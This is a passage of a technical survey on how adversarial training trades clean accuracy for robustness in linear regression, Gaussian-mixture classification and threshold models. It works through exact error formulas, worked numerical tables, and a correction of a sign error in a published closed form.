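The rise in standard error can't exceed the augmented estimator's whole error, wᵀΣw. This is at most λ_max‖w‖², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The rise is therefore at most λ_max times the difference in squared length, so γ = 1/λ_max suffices.

In the example, the squared lengths are 2 and 1, so the limit on the rise in error is 5 × (2 − 1) = 5. The actual rise is 0.5, so the limit can be loose. When Σ is the identity, the squared lengths differ by the same amount, but augmentation lowers the error.

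The upper bound on the loss of clean accuracy never grows as training points are added to the same set, because each new point either leaves the standard estimator unchanged or makes it longer, up to the length of θ*. The actual loss can still rise and fall below this bound. Once the training inputs span the space, both estimators equal θ* and the loss is zero. In the example, this takes three linearly independent training points. The trade-off in this model is therefore strictly a finite-sample effect.

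### Noise, other norms and other adversaries

The formula relies on noise-free labels. If the training label in the example has noise with variance σ², the perturbed copy has the same noisy label, and the augmented estimator spreads the noise over all three parameters. With Σ equal to the identity, the error against the true function is 1 + σ² for the standard estimator and 0.5 + 1.5σ² for the augmented one. Augmentation therefore increases the error whenever σ² exceeds 1, even though the norm and Σ match. Wu and colleagues also note that an augmented copy can raise the variance of the estimate, because its noise is correlated with the original's.

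Noise creates a similar problem when the extra data are independent samples. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied minimum-norm interpolation of two pooled datasets with random inputs. In some cases where the datasets had different true parameters, adding the second always raised error if the signal was weak relative to the noise. The second dataset's labels are not correct for the first task, so this harm is easier to explain than the harm in the noise-free example.

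The choice of Euclidean length matters less, since Raghunathan and colleagues also construct a case for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the parameters' absolute values. In one version, θ* = (1, 1, 1) and there are three possible inputs, A = (1.5, 1, 0), B = (0, 1, 1.5) and C = (1.5, 0, 1), all with label 2.5. The adversary can exchange A and B. If the training set contains only A, the standard estimator is (5/3, 0, 0), which is correct on C but predicts 0 on B. Adding B changes the solution to (0, 2.5, 0), which is correct on B but predicts 0 on C. If C is much more common than B, the standard error rises sharply. In a larger version that repeats these three coordinates many times, the ratio of the two errors grows at least in proportion to the number of repetitions.

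Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, found that common augmentations, such as randomly masking parts of the input, often add a large systematic error in overparameterised regression, where performance is measured by squared error. The same distortion often does no harm in classification, because the model only has to get the class right. A linear regression example may therefore overstate the harm to an image classifier.

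The formula also covers only perturbations that leave the label unchanged, which in a linear model are those perpendicular to θ*. An adversary that can move an input in any direction within a small Euclidean ball can also change the correct label. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) shows that when the model is overparameterised and the ball is small enough, the minimum-norm interpolant of the original data already minimises the adversarial loss. In the three-coordinate example this holds for any radius below 1, so adversarial training returns (0, 0, 1) and does not raise the standard error. A ball large enough to contain d has a radius of at least 1.73, and with a ball that large, adversarial training sets all the parameters to zero and the standard error doubles to 2.

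## Gaussian linear regression: exact trade-off curves at a given number of samples per parameter

An adversary that can move an input in any direction can also change its correct label. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) calculated the exact standard and robust error of adversarial training against this adversary, for linear regression with noisy labels and any ratio of training points to parameters. In their model, part of the loss in clean accuracy remains even with infinite data. The rest depends on the training sample and follows the reverse of the staircase pattern.

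### The adversary's best move

The p coordinates of each input x are independent standard normal variables, so the population covariance Σ is the identity. The label is y = xᵀθ* + w, where w is normal noise. The number of training points n and the number of parameters p grow without limit, while the sample ratio δ = n/p stays fixed. The squared length of θ* grows with p, so Javanmard and colleagues divide all errors by p. They write σ² for the noise variance divided by p and V² for ‖θ*‖²/p.

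The adversary may add any vector d of Euclidean length at most ε to the input. This changes the prediction by dᵀθ, which can take any value between −ε‖θ‖ and ε‖θ‖. To make the squared error as large as possible, the adversary points d along θ or against it, whichever moves the prediction further from the label. The adversarial loss is therefore

(|y − xᵀθ| + ε‖θ‖)²

and adversarial training minimises its average over the training set. Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a penalty ε²‖θ‖² on the length of θ, and a term 2ε‖θ‖·|y − xᵀθ| that combines the two.

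With p = 1,000, a typical input has a length of about 32, so an adversary with ε = 0.5 moves it by less than 2% of its length. Because the adversary's perturbation lies along θ, it changes the prediction about 32 times as much as a typical random perturbation of the same size.

On a new input, the error y − xᵀθ is normally distributed, which gives both errors in closed form. Let N = ‖θ‖/√p. Then

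Std(θ) = σ² + ‖θ − θ*‖²/p

Rob(θ) = Std(θ) + ε²N² + 2√(2/π) · εN · √Std(θ)

The standard error here includes the label noise, so it can't fall below σ². The last term of the robust error comes from the average absolute value of a normal variable, which is √(2/π) times its standard deviation.

### The limit with infinite data

The standard error is lowest at θ*, while the added terms in the robust error are lowest when θ is zero. Both errors depend only on the length of θ and its distance from θ*. Among all vectors of a given length, the one closest to θ* points in the same direction as θ*, so the best trade-offs are shortened copies of θ*.

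These compromises form the Pareto-optimal curve, the set of points at which neither error can fall without the other rising. Javanmard and colleagues trace it by minimising λ·Std(θ) + Rob(θ) for every weight λ ≥ 0. The solution is θ*/(1 + γ), where γ satisfies

γ = (ε² + √(2/π) · εA) / (1 + λ + √(2/π) · ε/A), with A = √Std(θ)/N

A very large λ gives γ = 0 and returns θ*. At λ = 0, the solution has the lowest possible robust error. The table lists values from these formulas for σ = V = 1 and ε = 0.5.

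| Parameters | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| θ* | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.74 θ* (λ = 1) | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| 0.52 θ* (λ = 0) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first three rows lie on the curve. The last row, for the model that predicts 0 for every input, does not, because both errors are lower for 0.52 θ*. Predicting 0 still gives a slightly lower robust error than using the true parameters.

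Shortening θ* by a small fraction lowers the robust error in proportion to that fraction, but raises the standard error only in proportion to the fraction's square. Going from θ* to 0.74 θ* achieves about 80% of the possible reduction in robust error, with about 30% of the increase in standard error that the full reduction would require.

This trade-off remains even with unlimited data. The adversary can shift the noise-free label, xᵀθ*, by up to half its standard deviation, but the robust error still compares the prediction with the label of the original input. The perturbations are therefore not consistent, and the robust error penalises an accurate model for responding to a real change in the input. At a radius of about 0.89, the most robust linear predictor gives the same prediction for every input.

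If the adversary could only move inputs perpendicular to θ*, the true parameters' standard and robust errors would both equal 1, and the trade-off curve would shrink to a single point. Javanmard and colleagues contrast their result with Raghunathan and colleagues' proposal that the trade-off comes from too little data. The two results are compatible because they concern different perturbations.

### What adversarial training reaches with a finite sample

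For a given δ, Javanmard and colleagues vary the radius used in training while keeping the test radius at 0.5. Each training radius gives one pair of errors, and the pairs form the algorithmic curve for that δ. Finite data separates this curve from the Pareto-optimal one, and Javanmard and colleagues prove that the algorithmic curve approaches the Pareto-optimal curve as δ grows.

For δ > 1, standard training is ordinary least squares, which has standard error σ²δ/(δ − 1) and N² = V² + σ²/(δ − 1). With σ = V = 1, both equal δ/(δ − 1), so the robust error is 2.05 times the standard error. The standard and robust errors are 1.11 and 2.28 at δ = 10, and 2.00 and 4.10 at δ = 2.

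Adversarial training has no such formula, but solving a small set of equations numerically gives its errors. The next table uses a radius of 0.5 in both training and testing. Its values are again computed for σ = V = 1, not taken from the paper. For δ = 0.5, standard training means the minimum-norm interpolant.

| Samples per parameter (δ) | Standard training: standard error, robust error | Adversarial training: standard error, robust error | Clean-accuracy cost |
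|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50, 4.42 | 2.40, 4.20 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 2.00, 4.10 | 1.42, 2.31 | −0.58 |
| 10 | 1.11, 2.28 | 1.25, 1.84 | +0.14 |
| Unlimited | 1.00, 2.05 | 1.23, 1.76 | +0.23 |

With two samples per parameter, adversarial training improves accuracy on unaltered inputs. It starts to reduce that accuracy between four and five samples per parameter, and the reduction then grows towards its limit of 0.23.

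Even with unlimited data, the standard error of adversarial training is 0.23 higher than that of least squares. A finite sample adds error to both methods. At δ = 2, it adds 1.00 to the standard error of least squares but only 0.19 to that of adversarial training, so the difference becomes 0.23 + 0.19 − 1.00 = −0.58. At δ = 10, it adds 0.11 and 0.02, respectively, and the difference is 0.14.

In this model, a shortage of data hides the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. Someone who measured only at small sample sizes would conclude that adversarial training leaves clean accuracy unchanged, or even improves it, and after collecting more data would find that it lowers clean accuracy.

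### How five numbers replace a random data matrix

The adversarially trained parameters depend on every entry of the n × p matrix X of training inputs, so their error is hard to calculate directly. Javanmard and colleagues use the Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem, which extends an inequality that Yehoram Gordon published in 1988. The theorem replaces an optimisation problem involving a random matrix with one involving only two random vectors.

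The first step is to rewrite the training problem so that X appears in a single product. Let z = (θ − θ*)/√p be the scaled parameter error. The training residuals become separate variables, tied to z by a constraint that a vector u of n multipliers enforces. The new problem minimises over z and the residuals and maximises over u, and X appears only in the term uᵀXz.

The theorem then permits the replacement

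uᵀXz → ‖z‖ gᵀu + ‖u‖ hᵀz

where g and h are vectors of n and p independent standard normal variables. In the limit, the minimising z has the same length in both problems. The theorem requires the rest of the objective to be convex in z and concave in u, and both vectors to stay within bounded sets. The adversarial loss is convex. For the second requirement, Javanmard and colleagues add bounds and prove that sufficiently loose ones don't change the solution.

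In the new problem, the best directions for z and u can be found by hand, which leaves only their lengths. The length of z is α, the size of the parameter error. A third number is the length of a further vector, which the authors introduce to separate the ‖θ‖ term from the residuals. The last two come from replacing awkward norms with squares, using the identity

‖a‖ = min over τ > 0 of ‖a‖²/(2τ) + τ/2

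As n and p grow, averages over the entries of g and h converge to fixed values, leaving a deterministic minimax problem in five scalars with a unique solution. The limiting standard error is σ² + α², and a second formula gives the length of θ. These two quantities determine the robust error.

The theorem describes a limit, but its predictions are accurate at moderate sizes. When Javanmard and colleagues trained models by gradient descent with p = 1,000, the measured errors were close to the predicted curves.

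### Why scarce data favours adversarial training

Adversarial training improves accuracy on small samples because it shortens the estimate. In the limit, the trained parameters behave like kθ* plus a random error that has no preferred direction. The standard error is then

σ² + (1 − k)²V² + variance of the random error

For least squares, k is 1 and the variance is σ²/(δ − 1), which is large when δ is near 1. Adversarial training lowers k, which adds a systematic error, but it also reduces the variance. These are the computed values for the same example:

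| δ | Variance, least squares | Variance, adversarial training | Systematic error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

At δ = 2, adversarial training removes 0.74 of variance and adds 0.17 of systematic error. At δ = 10, the variance is only 0.11, so the added systematic error outweighs any reduction in variance.

A small radius is a different matter. For δ > 1, Javanmard and colleagues show that the standard error at first changes with ε at the rate

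−2√(2/π) · σ³δ^(3/2) / [(δ − 1)² √(σ² + V²(δ − 1))]

This rate is negative for every finite δ, so training against a sufficiently weak adversary always improves accuracy if there is label noise. With σ = V = 1, the rate is −3.2 at δ = 2, −0.20 at δ = 10 and −0.016 at δ = 100, so the benefit soon becomes negligible as δ grows. At δ = 10, the paper finds that the standard error starts to rise at a radius of about 0.15, by which point adversarial training has lowered it by only about 0.01.

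The benefit depends on noise through the factor σ³. Without noise, least squares recovers θ* exactly once δ exceeds 1, so adversarial training has no variance to remove.

The sloping staircase showed the reverse pattern because its robust function was complex. Gaussian regression is closer to the staircase with no slope, because robustness favours shorter parameter vectors, which are also less sensitive to noise.

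Gaussian regression and the staircase problem also behave differently in large samples, because the adversary in Gaussian regression moves inputs to positions where their labels are wrong. This biases the estimate however large the sample is. In the staircase problem, the labels remain correct after the perturbations, so this bias doesn't arise.

Javanmard and colleagues connect their result with a similar pattern that Tsipras and colleagues found in neural networks. The causes may differ, since the neural network pattern was clearest on handwritten digits, which have few wrong labels.

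In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) later showed that the shortening also appears during training with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each new training point. For adversarial least squares, the error evolves like that of ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a penalty on ‖θ‖² that both change during training, up to constant factors. If training converges, it converges to the solution of a ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

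The strength of this penalty depends partly on the learning rate, so two runs with the same ε can shrink the parameters by different amounts. Sabelli also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust parameters, although a constant rate can guarantee steady progress for ordinary least squares without noise. Some of the trade-off measured in a real training run may therefore come from the optimiser's settings, which the formulas for the exact minimiser do not include.

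### The double-descent peak moves with ε

Javanmard and colleagues also plot the standard error against p/n, the number of parameters per training point. With adversarial training, the curve still has a double-descent shape, but its peak moves from p/n = 1 to larger values as ε grows.

In the computed example with a radius of 0.5, the standard error of adversarial training peaks at a p/n above 1, whereas least squares diverges at p/n = 1. The error of adversarial training is about 1.9 at p/n = 1 and about 2.4 at p/n = 2. With very many parameters per sample, it returns to 2, the error of predicting zero.

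The peak moves because adversarial training delays interpolation to larger p/n. Fitting noisy labels exactly requires a long parameter vector, which the adversary can exploit, so the model leaves some error on the training points until p/n is large enough for a shorter vector to fit them. In the example, it fits about 8% of the training points exactly at p/n = 1/2, 27% at p/n = 1 and 87% at p/n = 2.

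The two training methods therefore peak at different sample sizes, and the gap between them at a single size near one of the peaks is weak evidence of the gap at other sizes.

A linear model has one parameter per input coordinate, so the two numbers can't vary independently. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) studies random features regression, which lets them differ. The model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights and whose second layer is trained. The labels are still a linear function of the inputs plus noise.

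Without an adversary, the error in the main example is lowest when the network is infinitely wide. With an adversary, the peak again moves towards wider networks, and more width often raises the robust error. In one setting, with a weak adversary but at least 100 training points per input coordinate, the robust error rose with width over the whole range. These results concern robust error, so they do not show how width affects the loss of clean accuracy.

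For a strong adversary, with ε of 1 or more, Hassani and Javanmard found that the trained network had a higher robust error than a model that always predicts zero, at every width they considered. The same happens in the linear example at δ = 2, where adversarial training with the test adversary's radius of 0.5 gives a robust error of 2.31 and predicting zero gives 2.00. Training with a radius of about 1.25 would set all the parameters to zero and so reduce the robust error against the same test adversary to 2.00. On a small sample, the radius that matches the test adversary is therefore not always the best one to train with.

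### Other norms and unequal variances

The results so far assume a Euclidean adversary and inputs that vary equally in every direction. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) extends the infinite-data analysis to any norm and any covariance Σ. The robust error formula keeps its form, but ‖θ‖ becomes the dual norm of θ, which is the largest change in prediction that a perturbation of size 1 can cause.

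For an ℓ∞ adversary, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. A parameter vector with a single nonzero entry of 10 and one with 100 entries of 1 both have Euclidean length 10, so a Euclidean adversary can change the two models' predictions equally. An ℓ∞ adversary can change the second model's prediction ten times as much as the first's, because it can shift all 100 coordinates at once.

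Dohmatob and Scetbon show that a simple rule comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible robust error. The rule chooses the θ that minimises

(θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + ε² · (dual norm of θ)²

For a Euclidean adversary, this is ridge regression with a penalty of ε². If Σ is diagonal, it multiplies each true parameter by Σⱼ/(Σⱼ + ε²), where Σⱼ is the variance of coordinate j. With ε = 0.5, a parameter whose coordinate has variance 5 keeps 95% of its value, and one whose coordinate has variance 1 keeps 80%. Parameters on low-variance coordinates shrink more because shrinking them reduces accuracy less, while the adversary can move any coordinate equally far.

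The standard error of this rule is called the "free lunch" threshold. A model allowed at least this much standard error can be as robust as any linear model, up to a constant factor. Requiring a lower standard error may reduce robustness.

The constant factor matters for any claim that robustness requires no loss of clean accuracy. In the example with σ = V = 1 and Σ equal to the identity, the rule gives 0.8 θ*, with a standard error of 1.04 and a robust error of 1.85. The lowest possible robust error is 1.76, so the rule comes within about 5% of it with a small but nonzero loss of clean accuracy, less than a fifth of the loss needed to reach the minimum. These results describe the best models that exist, so they extend the Pareto-optimal curve but leave open how quickly training approaches it for other norms.

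### Linear classification with label-preserving attacks

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, distinguish perturbations that change xᵀw*, where w* holds the true weights, from those that don't. The correct label in their classification problem depends on the sign, or more generally the value, of xᵀw*. An attack is consistent if it changes the trained classifier's answer but leaves xᵀw* unchanged, so the perturbation must be perpendicular to w*.

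For a Euclidean adversary, such an attack can use only the part of the trained weights ŵ that is perpendicular to w*. If φ is the angle between the two vectors, a consistent attack of radius ε succeeds exactly when

ε‖ŵ‖ sin φ ≥ |xᵀŵ|

An unrestricted adversary satisfies the same condition without the factor sin φ. Therefore, when labels are noise-free, a consistent adversary of radius ε causes the same robust error as an unrestricted one of radius ε sin φ.

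The next table gives computed errors for noise-free labels and normally distributed inputs. The adversary can shift the classifier's score by up to half the score's standard deviation. The cosine of φ measures how well the classifier has learned the true direction.

| Cosine of the angle | Standard error | Robust error, consistent attacks | Robust error, unrestricted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14% | 25% | 41% |
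| 0.99 | 5% | 8% | 38% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 38% |

As the classifier improves, the error from consistent attacks falls to zero, while the error from unrestricted attacks barely changes. In the last row, every successful attack moves an input across the true boundary, and the robust error counts the classifier's correct response to that move as a mistake. A study that reports only the unrestricted error could miss most of the improvement from more data.

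Vilucchio and colleagues call vulnerability to consistent attacks irreducible because, for typical true weights, no method can make φ exactly zero at a finite ratio δ of samples to dimensions. However, they cite a result that the error of the best possible estimator falls in proportion to 1/δ. The vulnerability is therefore a finite-sample effect that disappears in the limit of unlimited data.

They also derive exact errors for trained classifiers, again using Gordon's inequality in the proof. All their measures of robust error fall as the number of samples per dimension grows, and the error from consistent attacks falls faster than the error from unrestricted attacks.

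The effect of adding parameters is less regular. In a model where the classifier sees transformed versions of hidden variables, adding features lowered the total error under consistent attacks over the plotted range. The share of inputs classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it stayed level or rose slightly. With extremely many features, both trends reverse. A trained two-layer network showed the same qualitative trends on the same kind of data.

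These measures all count errors under attack, so they do not measure how much robust training reduces clean accuracy. They do show that the irreducible conflict in the Gaussian models arises because the adversary is allowed to change the label.

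## Gaussian mixtures: when more data helps, and when it widens the gap

In Gaussian regression, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more as the sample grows, and part of that reduction remains however large the sample gets. In classification with two overlapping Gaussian classes and a weak enough adversary, the reduction grows with the sample at first and then shrinks to zero.

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved that the gap between the two kinds of model can widen as the training set grows. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) then concluded that the robust model's own standard error can fall, rise and fall again as training data is added. That conclusion depends on an incorrect formula for the trained weights. With the correct weights, the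 gap still widens and then closes, but for these adversaries the robust model's standard error only falls.

### A linear model with bounded weights

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Coordinate j of the input follows a normal distribution with mean yμ(j) and standard deviation σ(j), independently of the other coordinates. The number μ(j) ≥ 0 is the strength of the signal in that coordinate. A linear classifier with weights w(j) answers with the sign of its score, Σⱼ w(j)x(j). Both papers measure error with the linear loss

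ℓ(x, y; w) = −y Σⱼ w(j)x(j)

This loss decreases as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. It has no minimum, because doubling the weights of a good classifier makes its loss twice as negative, so both papers restrict every weight to between −W and W.

The training data matter only through the averages

u(j) = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ(j)

Each average follows a normal distribution with mean μ(j) and standard deviation σ(j)/√n. Standard training sets w(j) to W if u(j) is positive and to −W if it is negative. It gets a coordinate wrong only when sampling noise gives the average the wrong sign, which becomes rare as n grows.

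The adversary can shift every coordinate by up to ε. Its best move is to shift each one against the weight, which adds ε|w(j)| to the loss whatever the input is. Adversarial training therefore maximises

Σⱼ [ w(j)u(j) − ε|w(j)| ]

Min and colleagues divide adversaries into three regimes. They prove that against a weak adversary, with ε below some fraction δ₁ of the smallest μ(j), the standard error of the robust model falls with every added training point. Against a strong adversary, with ε at least as large as the largest μ(j), the error rises with every added point once the training set passes some size.

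In the medium regime, ε is just below the signal strength. It is smaller than every μ(j) but larger than a fraction δ₂ of the largest, and the ratio μ(j)/σ(j) is the same in every coordinate. For this case, the theorem describes double descent in the number of samples. If all coordinates also have the same mean and standard deviation, the stage in which more data hurts becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches the signal strength.

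### A sign error in the trained weights

The proof of these results uses a closed form for the robust weights, which Min and colleagues credit to a lemma of Chen and colleagues:

w = W · sign(u − ε · sign(u))

If the average u is larger than ε, this gives W, the same weight as standard training. If u is between 0 and ε, it gives −W, so adversarial training would choose a weight with the opposite sign from u.

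Checking one case shows that this can't be right. Let W = 1, u = 0.5 and ε = 0.9. A weight of 1 gives the training objective a value of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. A weight of −1 gives −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4, and a weight of 0 gives 0. The closed form selects −1, which is the worst of the three. In general, any nonzero weight costs ε per unit of its size and earns at most |u| per unit, so the maximiser is

w = W · sign(u) if |u| > ε, and w = 0 if |u| < ε

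The slip occurs partway through Chen and colleagues' proof. They correctly find that the best weight has the same sign as u, and use this to replace ε|w| with εw · sign(u). The two expressions are equal only while w and u have the same sign, but the proof then maximises over all weights. When w has the opposite sign, the adversary's damage raises the new objective instead of lowering it. An appendix to the same preprint, on regression with one training point, uses the zero solution.

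The next table compares the two formulas for a single coordinate with μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9. Min and colleagues use the same μ and σ to illustrate their regimes, but the values below come from a direct calculation, not from either paper. Each entry is the expected linear loss on unaltered inputs divided by W, so −1 is the best possible value and 0 corresponds to guessing.

| Training points | Standard training | Adversarial training, printed formula | Adversarial training, correct weights | Gap with correct weights |
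|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.36 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| 20 | −0.97 | −0.20 | −0.59 | 0.39 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.89 | −0.94 | 0.06 |

With the printed formula, the loss rises between 2 and about 19 training points and then falls again, but it falls throughout when the weights are correct.

The same holds for every ε below μ. The expected loss with the correct weights is

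−Wμ · [ P(u > ε) − P(u < −ε) ]

As n grows, u concentrates around μ. Since ε is smaller than μ, the first probability rises towards 1 and the second falls towards 0, so the loss can only fall. With several coordinates, the total loss is a sum of such terms, so it falls with n whenever ε is below the smallest μ(j). Min and colleagues' result for weak adversaries therefore also holds for medium ones, and this model has no separate medium regime.

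The abstract of the version that Min and colleagues published in 2021 still includes the double-descent curve. Their result for strong adversaries still holds when ε exceeds μ. The probability that u is larger than ε then eventually falls to zero, and the loss rises towards 0. The result fails when ε = μ, which their theorem also counts as strong. In that case u exceeds ε half of the time at every sample size, and the loss for a single coordinate keeps falling towards −Wμ/2.

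### Why the gap widens before it closes

The error in the formula affects Chen and colleagues' result much less, because that result concerns the difference between the two models. The printed and correct formulas differ only when |u| is below ε. In that case, standard training gives a weight of W or −W, the printed formula gives the opposite weight, and the correct solution is 0, halfway between them. The correct gap is therefore half the printed one at every sample size and in the limit of unlimited data, and it widens and narrows at the same points.

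This comparison holds for any given u, so the inputs need not be Gaussian. It also applies to the Bernoulli model that Chen and colleagues analyse, in which each coordinate takes one of two values.

For one coordinate, the correct gap is

Wμ · [ P(0 < u < ε) − P(−ε < u < 0) ]

In both cases, adversarial training drops the coordinate and standard training uses it. Dropping it hurts when the average has the correct sign and helps when it has the wrong one. With 2 training points in the example, these cases have probabilities 0.23 and 0.15, so the harm and the benefit nearly cancel. With 20 points, the average almost never has the wrong sign, but it still falls between 0 and 0.9 about 40% of the time, and adversarial training then discards a useful coordinate. With 1,000 points, the average falls below 0.9 only 6% of the time.

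The gap peaks at about 24 training points. For any ε below μ, adding data widens the gap up to a single peak and then shrinks it to zero, so the trade-off is a finite-sample effect. As ε approaches μ, the peak moves to larger samples, because it takes more data to establish that the average exceeds ε.

Linear loss is an unusual measure of accuracy because it rewards large scores without limit, but with a single coordinate it is easy to convert into an error rate. The classes in the example overlap so much that a classifier with the correct sign is wrong on 31% of inputs, one with the wrong sign on 69%, and one with zero weight, which has to guess, on 50%. At 20 training points, the expected error rate is therefore about 31% for standard training and 39% for adversarial training. At 1,000 points, the difference is about one percentage point. With many coordinates, the conversion is not this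 simple, because a classifier can give several of them zero weight and still classify most inputs correctly.

### Adversaries stronger than the signal

If ε is larger than μ, the gap grows with every added training point. The average u converges to μ, which is below ε, so adversarial training sets the weight to 0 and the gap converges to Wμ.

More data hurts here because it makes adversarial training more likely to choose a weight of 0, which minimizes the expected adversarial loss. A positive weight w has an expected loss of (ε − μ)w, which is above zero, while a weight of 0 has a loss of zero. In a small sample, the average sometimes exceeds ε by chance, and training then returns a weight that is accurate but not robust. This is less likely with a larger sample.

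Min and colleagues take such results as a sign that robust learning may need fundamentally new methods. Against strong adversaries in this model, no method could help, because every accurate weight has a higher adversarial loss than a weight of 0. The sample size affects how closely training approaches the robust optimum, but the conflict between accuracy and robustness is the same at every n.

Both kinds of trade-off can occur in one classifier. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 1, another has a mean of 0.2, and ε = 0.5. With enough data, adversarial training keeps the stronger coordinate and drops the weaker one. The stronger coordinate's part of the gap vanishes, but dropping the weaker one leaves a permanent gap of 0.2W. Adversarial training drops the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example in the same way.

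Min and colleagues also built a problem in which the loss counts mistakes. Their Manhattan model has N columns with two possible inputs in each, one at height μ with label +1 and one at height −μ with label −1. All 2N inputs are equally likely. A classifier is a step function that sets a boundary height for each column and labels inputs above it +1. When several boundaries tie for the fewest mistakes under attack, training chooses the one closest to height 0 overall.

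Suppose the training set contains only the upper input in some column. The adversary can move it down to μ − ε. If ε is smaller than μ, a boundary at 0 is low enough. If ε is larger, the boundary has to drop to μ − ε, which is below 0 but still above the lower input as long as ε is less than 2μ. A classifier trained against an adversary with ε below 2μ therefore classifies every unaltered input correctly at any sample size, even though no boundary can protect both inputs in a column once ε exceeds μ.

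When ε passes 2μ, the boundary drops below the lower input, which then gets the wrong label. Every column in the training set now contributes one mistake out of two inputs, while columns that the sample has missed keep their boundary at 0 and contribute none. The expected standard error is

½ · [ 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ]

With ten columns, this is 5% after one training point, 33% after ten and almost 50% after fifty. (The paper's proof omits the factor of ½, but this does not affect the direction.) Min and colleagues describe the model as highly simplified and meant only to show that the strong regime does not depend on linear loss. It does show that, but the cause is again a conflict in the task itself. An adversary with ε above 2μ can move an input past the position of the other class, so every classifier that protects one class in a column must misclassify the other.

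They also simulated linear regression with one input variable, where the label is w*x plus noise and the test loss is the squared difference between the fitted coefficient and w*. The loss fell with n when the radius was small and rose when it was large. As in the Gaussian regression of Javanmard and colleagues, adversarial training makes the fitted coefficient too small even with unlimited data. The radius determines the size of this permanent error and whether the loss falls or rises towards it as n grows.

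The curves changed from falling to rising at a radius between 0.6 and 0.8 for inputs from a standard normal distribution, and between 4 and 7 for inputs equal to 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 5. Min and colleagues suggest that the Poisson inputs are more robust because they are whole numbers, so distinct values are at least 1 apart. A simpler explanation is that the Poisson inputs are larger, with a root mean square of about 6.4 compared with 1 for the normal inputs. Dividing the Poisson range by 6.4 gives about 0.6 to 1.1, which contains the range for normal inputs.

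### Simulations with an adversary weaker than the signal

Another simulation by Min and colleagues provides the evidence that more data can raise the standard error through a finite-sample effect. It uses a single coordinate with μ = σ = 1 and counts mistakes instead of using linear loss. The classifier assigns the label +1 to inputs above a threshold. The best threshold for unaltered inputs is 0, which misclassifies 16% of them.

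For a threshold classifier, the worst-case adversary moves every positive input down by ε and every negative input up by ε, so adversarial training means finding the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the shifted points. All thresholds between two neighbouring shifted points make the same number of mistakes. Min and colleagues broke these ties in two ways, by choosing a random point in the best interval and by choosing the point in it closest to 0. The second rule favours adversarial training by using knowledge that no learner would have.

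For ε up to about 0.5, the standard error fell with n after the first three points, and for ε above 1 it rose. For values between 0.7 and 1, it rose and then fell. This happened under both rules, so tie-breaking did not cause it. Neither did the formula for the linear weights, which this simulation does not use. Counting mistakes therefore produces something like the medium regime that disappears under linear loss, though with a rise and a fall instead of the three stages of double descent.

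The shifted distributions suggest why. With ε = 0.9, the positive inputs have a mean of 0.1 after the shift and the negative inputs have a mean of −0.1. A threshold at 0 then misclassifies 46% of the shifted points, while a threshold beyond all the data gives every input the same label and misclassifies 50%. Reliably telling these two rates apart takes on the order of a thousand training points. With fewer, a threshold far from 0 often fits the training set better by chance. The most extreme training points also lie further out in a larger sample, which probably explains why the error rises before it falls.

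With unlimited data, a threshold of 0 is best for both objectives as long as ε is below 1, so the loss of accuracy at ε = 0.9 is a finite-sample effect. If ε exceeds 1, the attack shifts the class means past each other. The threshold that makes the fewest mistakes under attack then moves towards infinity as the sample grows, until the classifier gives every input the same label. Its error on unperturbed inputs approaches 50%, compared with 16% for standard training.

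Min and colleagues found a lower transition for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss. This loss is zero when the score is at least 1 on the correct side and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The inputs had two coordinates, each with μ = σ = 1. As n grew, the test loss on unaltered inputs fell for small ε and rose for large ε, with the transition between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.7. At ε = 0.7, more data raised the loss even though ε was smaller than the signal μ.

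The hinge loss used in training can rise without the classifier making more mistakes. The two coordinates are equally informative, so with unlimited data and ε below 1, both training methods give them equal positive weights. The two classifiers therefore have the same boundary and misclassify the same 8% of inputs. They differ only in the size of the weights, which adversarial training reduces. At ε = 0.7, and without the usual penalty on large weights, this reduction raises the hinge loss on unaltered inputs from about 0.19 to about 0.24. The simulation shows that more data can increase the hinge loss, but it is weak evidence of a lasting drop in accuracy.

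### How far adversarial training can move the boundary

In the symmetric Gaussian problems, adversarial training with ε below μ does not move the ideal boundary. For less regular classes, the boundary moves even with unlimited data. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a limit on how far it can move, both with unlimited data and with a large enough finite sample. Their classifier can assign any set of inputs to class 1, so an overly simple model class can't cause any loss.

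The most accurate classifier assigns an input to class 1 wherever that class has the higher density, so its boundary runs where the two densities are equal. For a smooth boundary and a Euclidean adversary with a small radius, the adversarially trained boundary satisfies a different condition:

ρ₁(x − εν) · Πᵢ(1 − κᵢε) = ρ₀(x + εν) · Πᵢ(1 + κᵢε)
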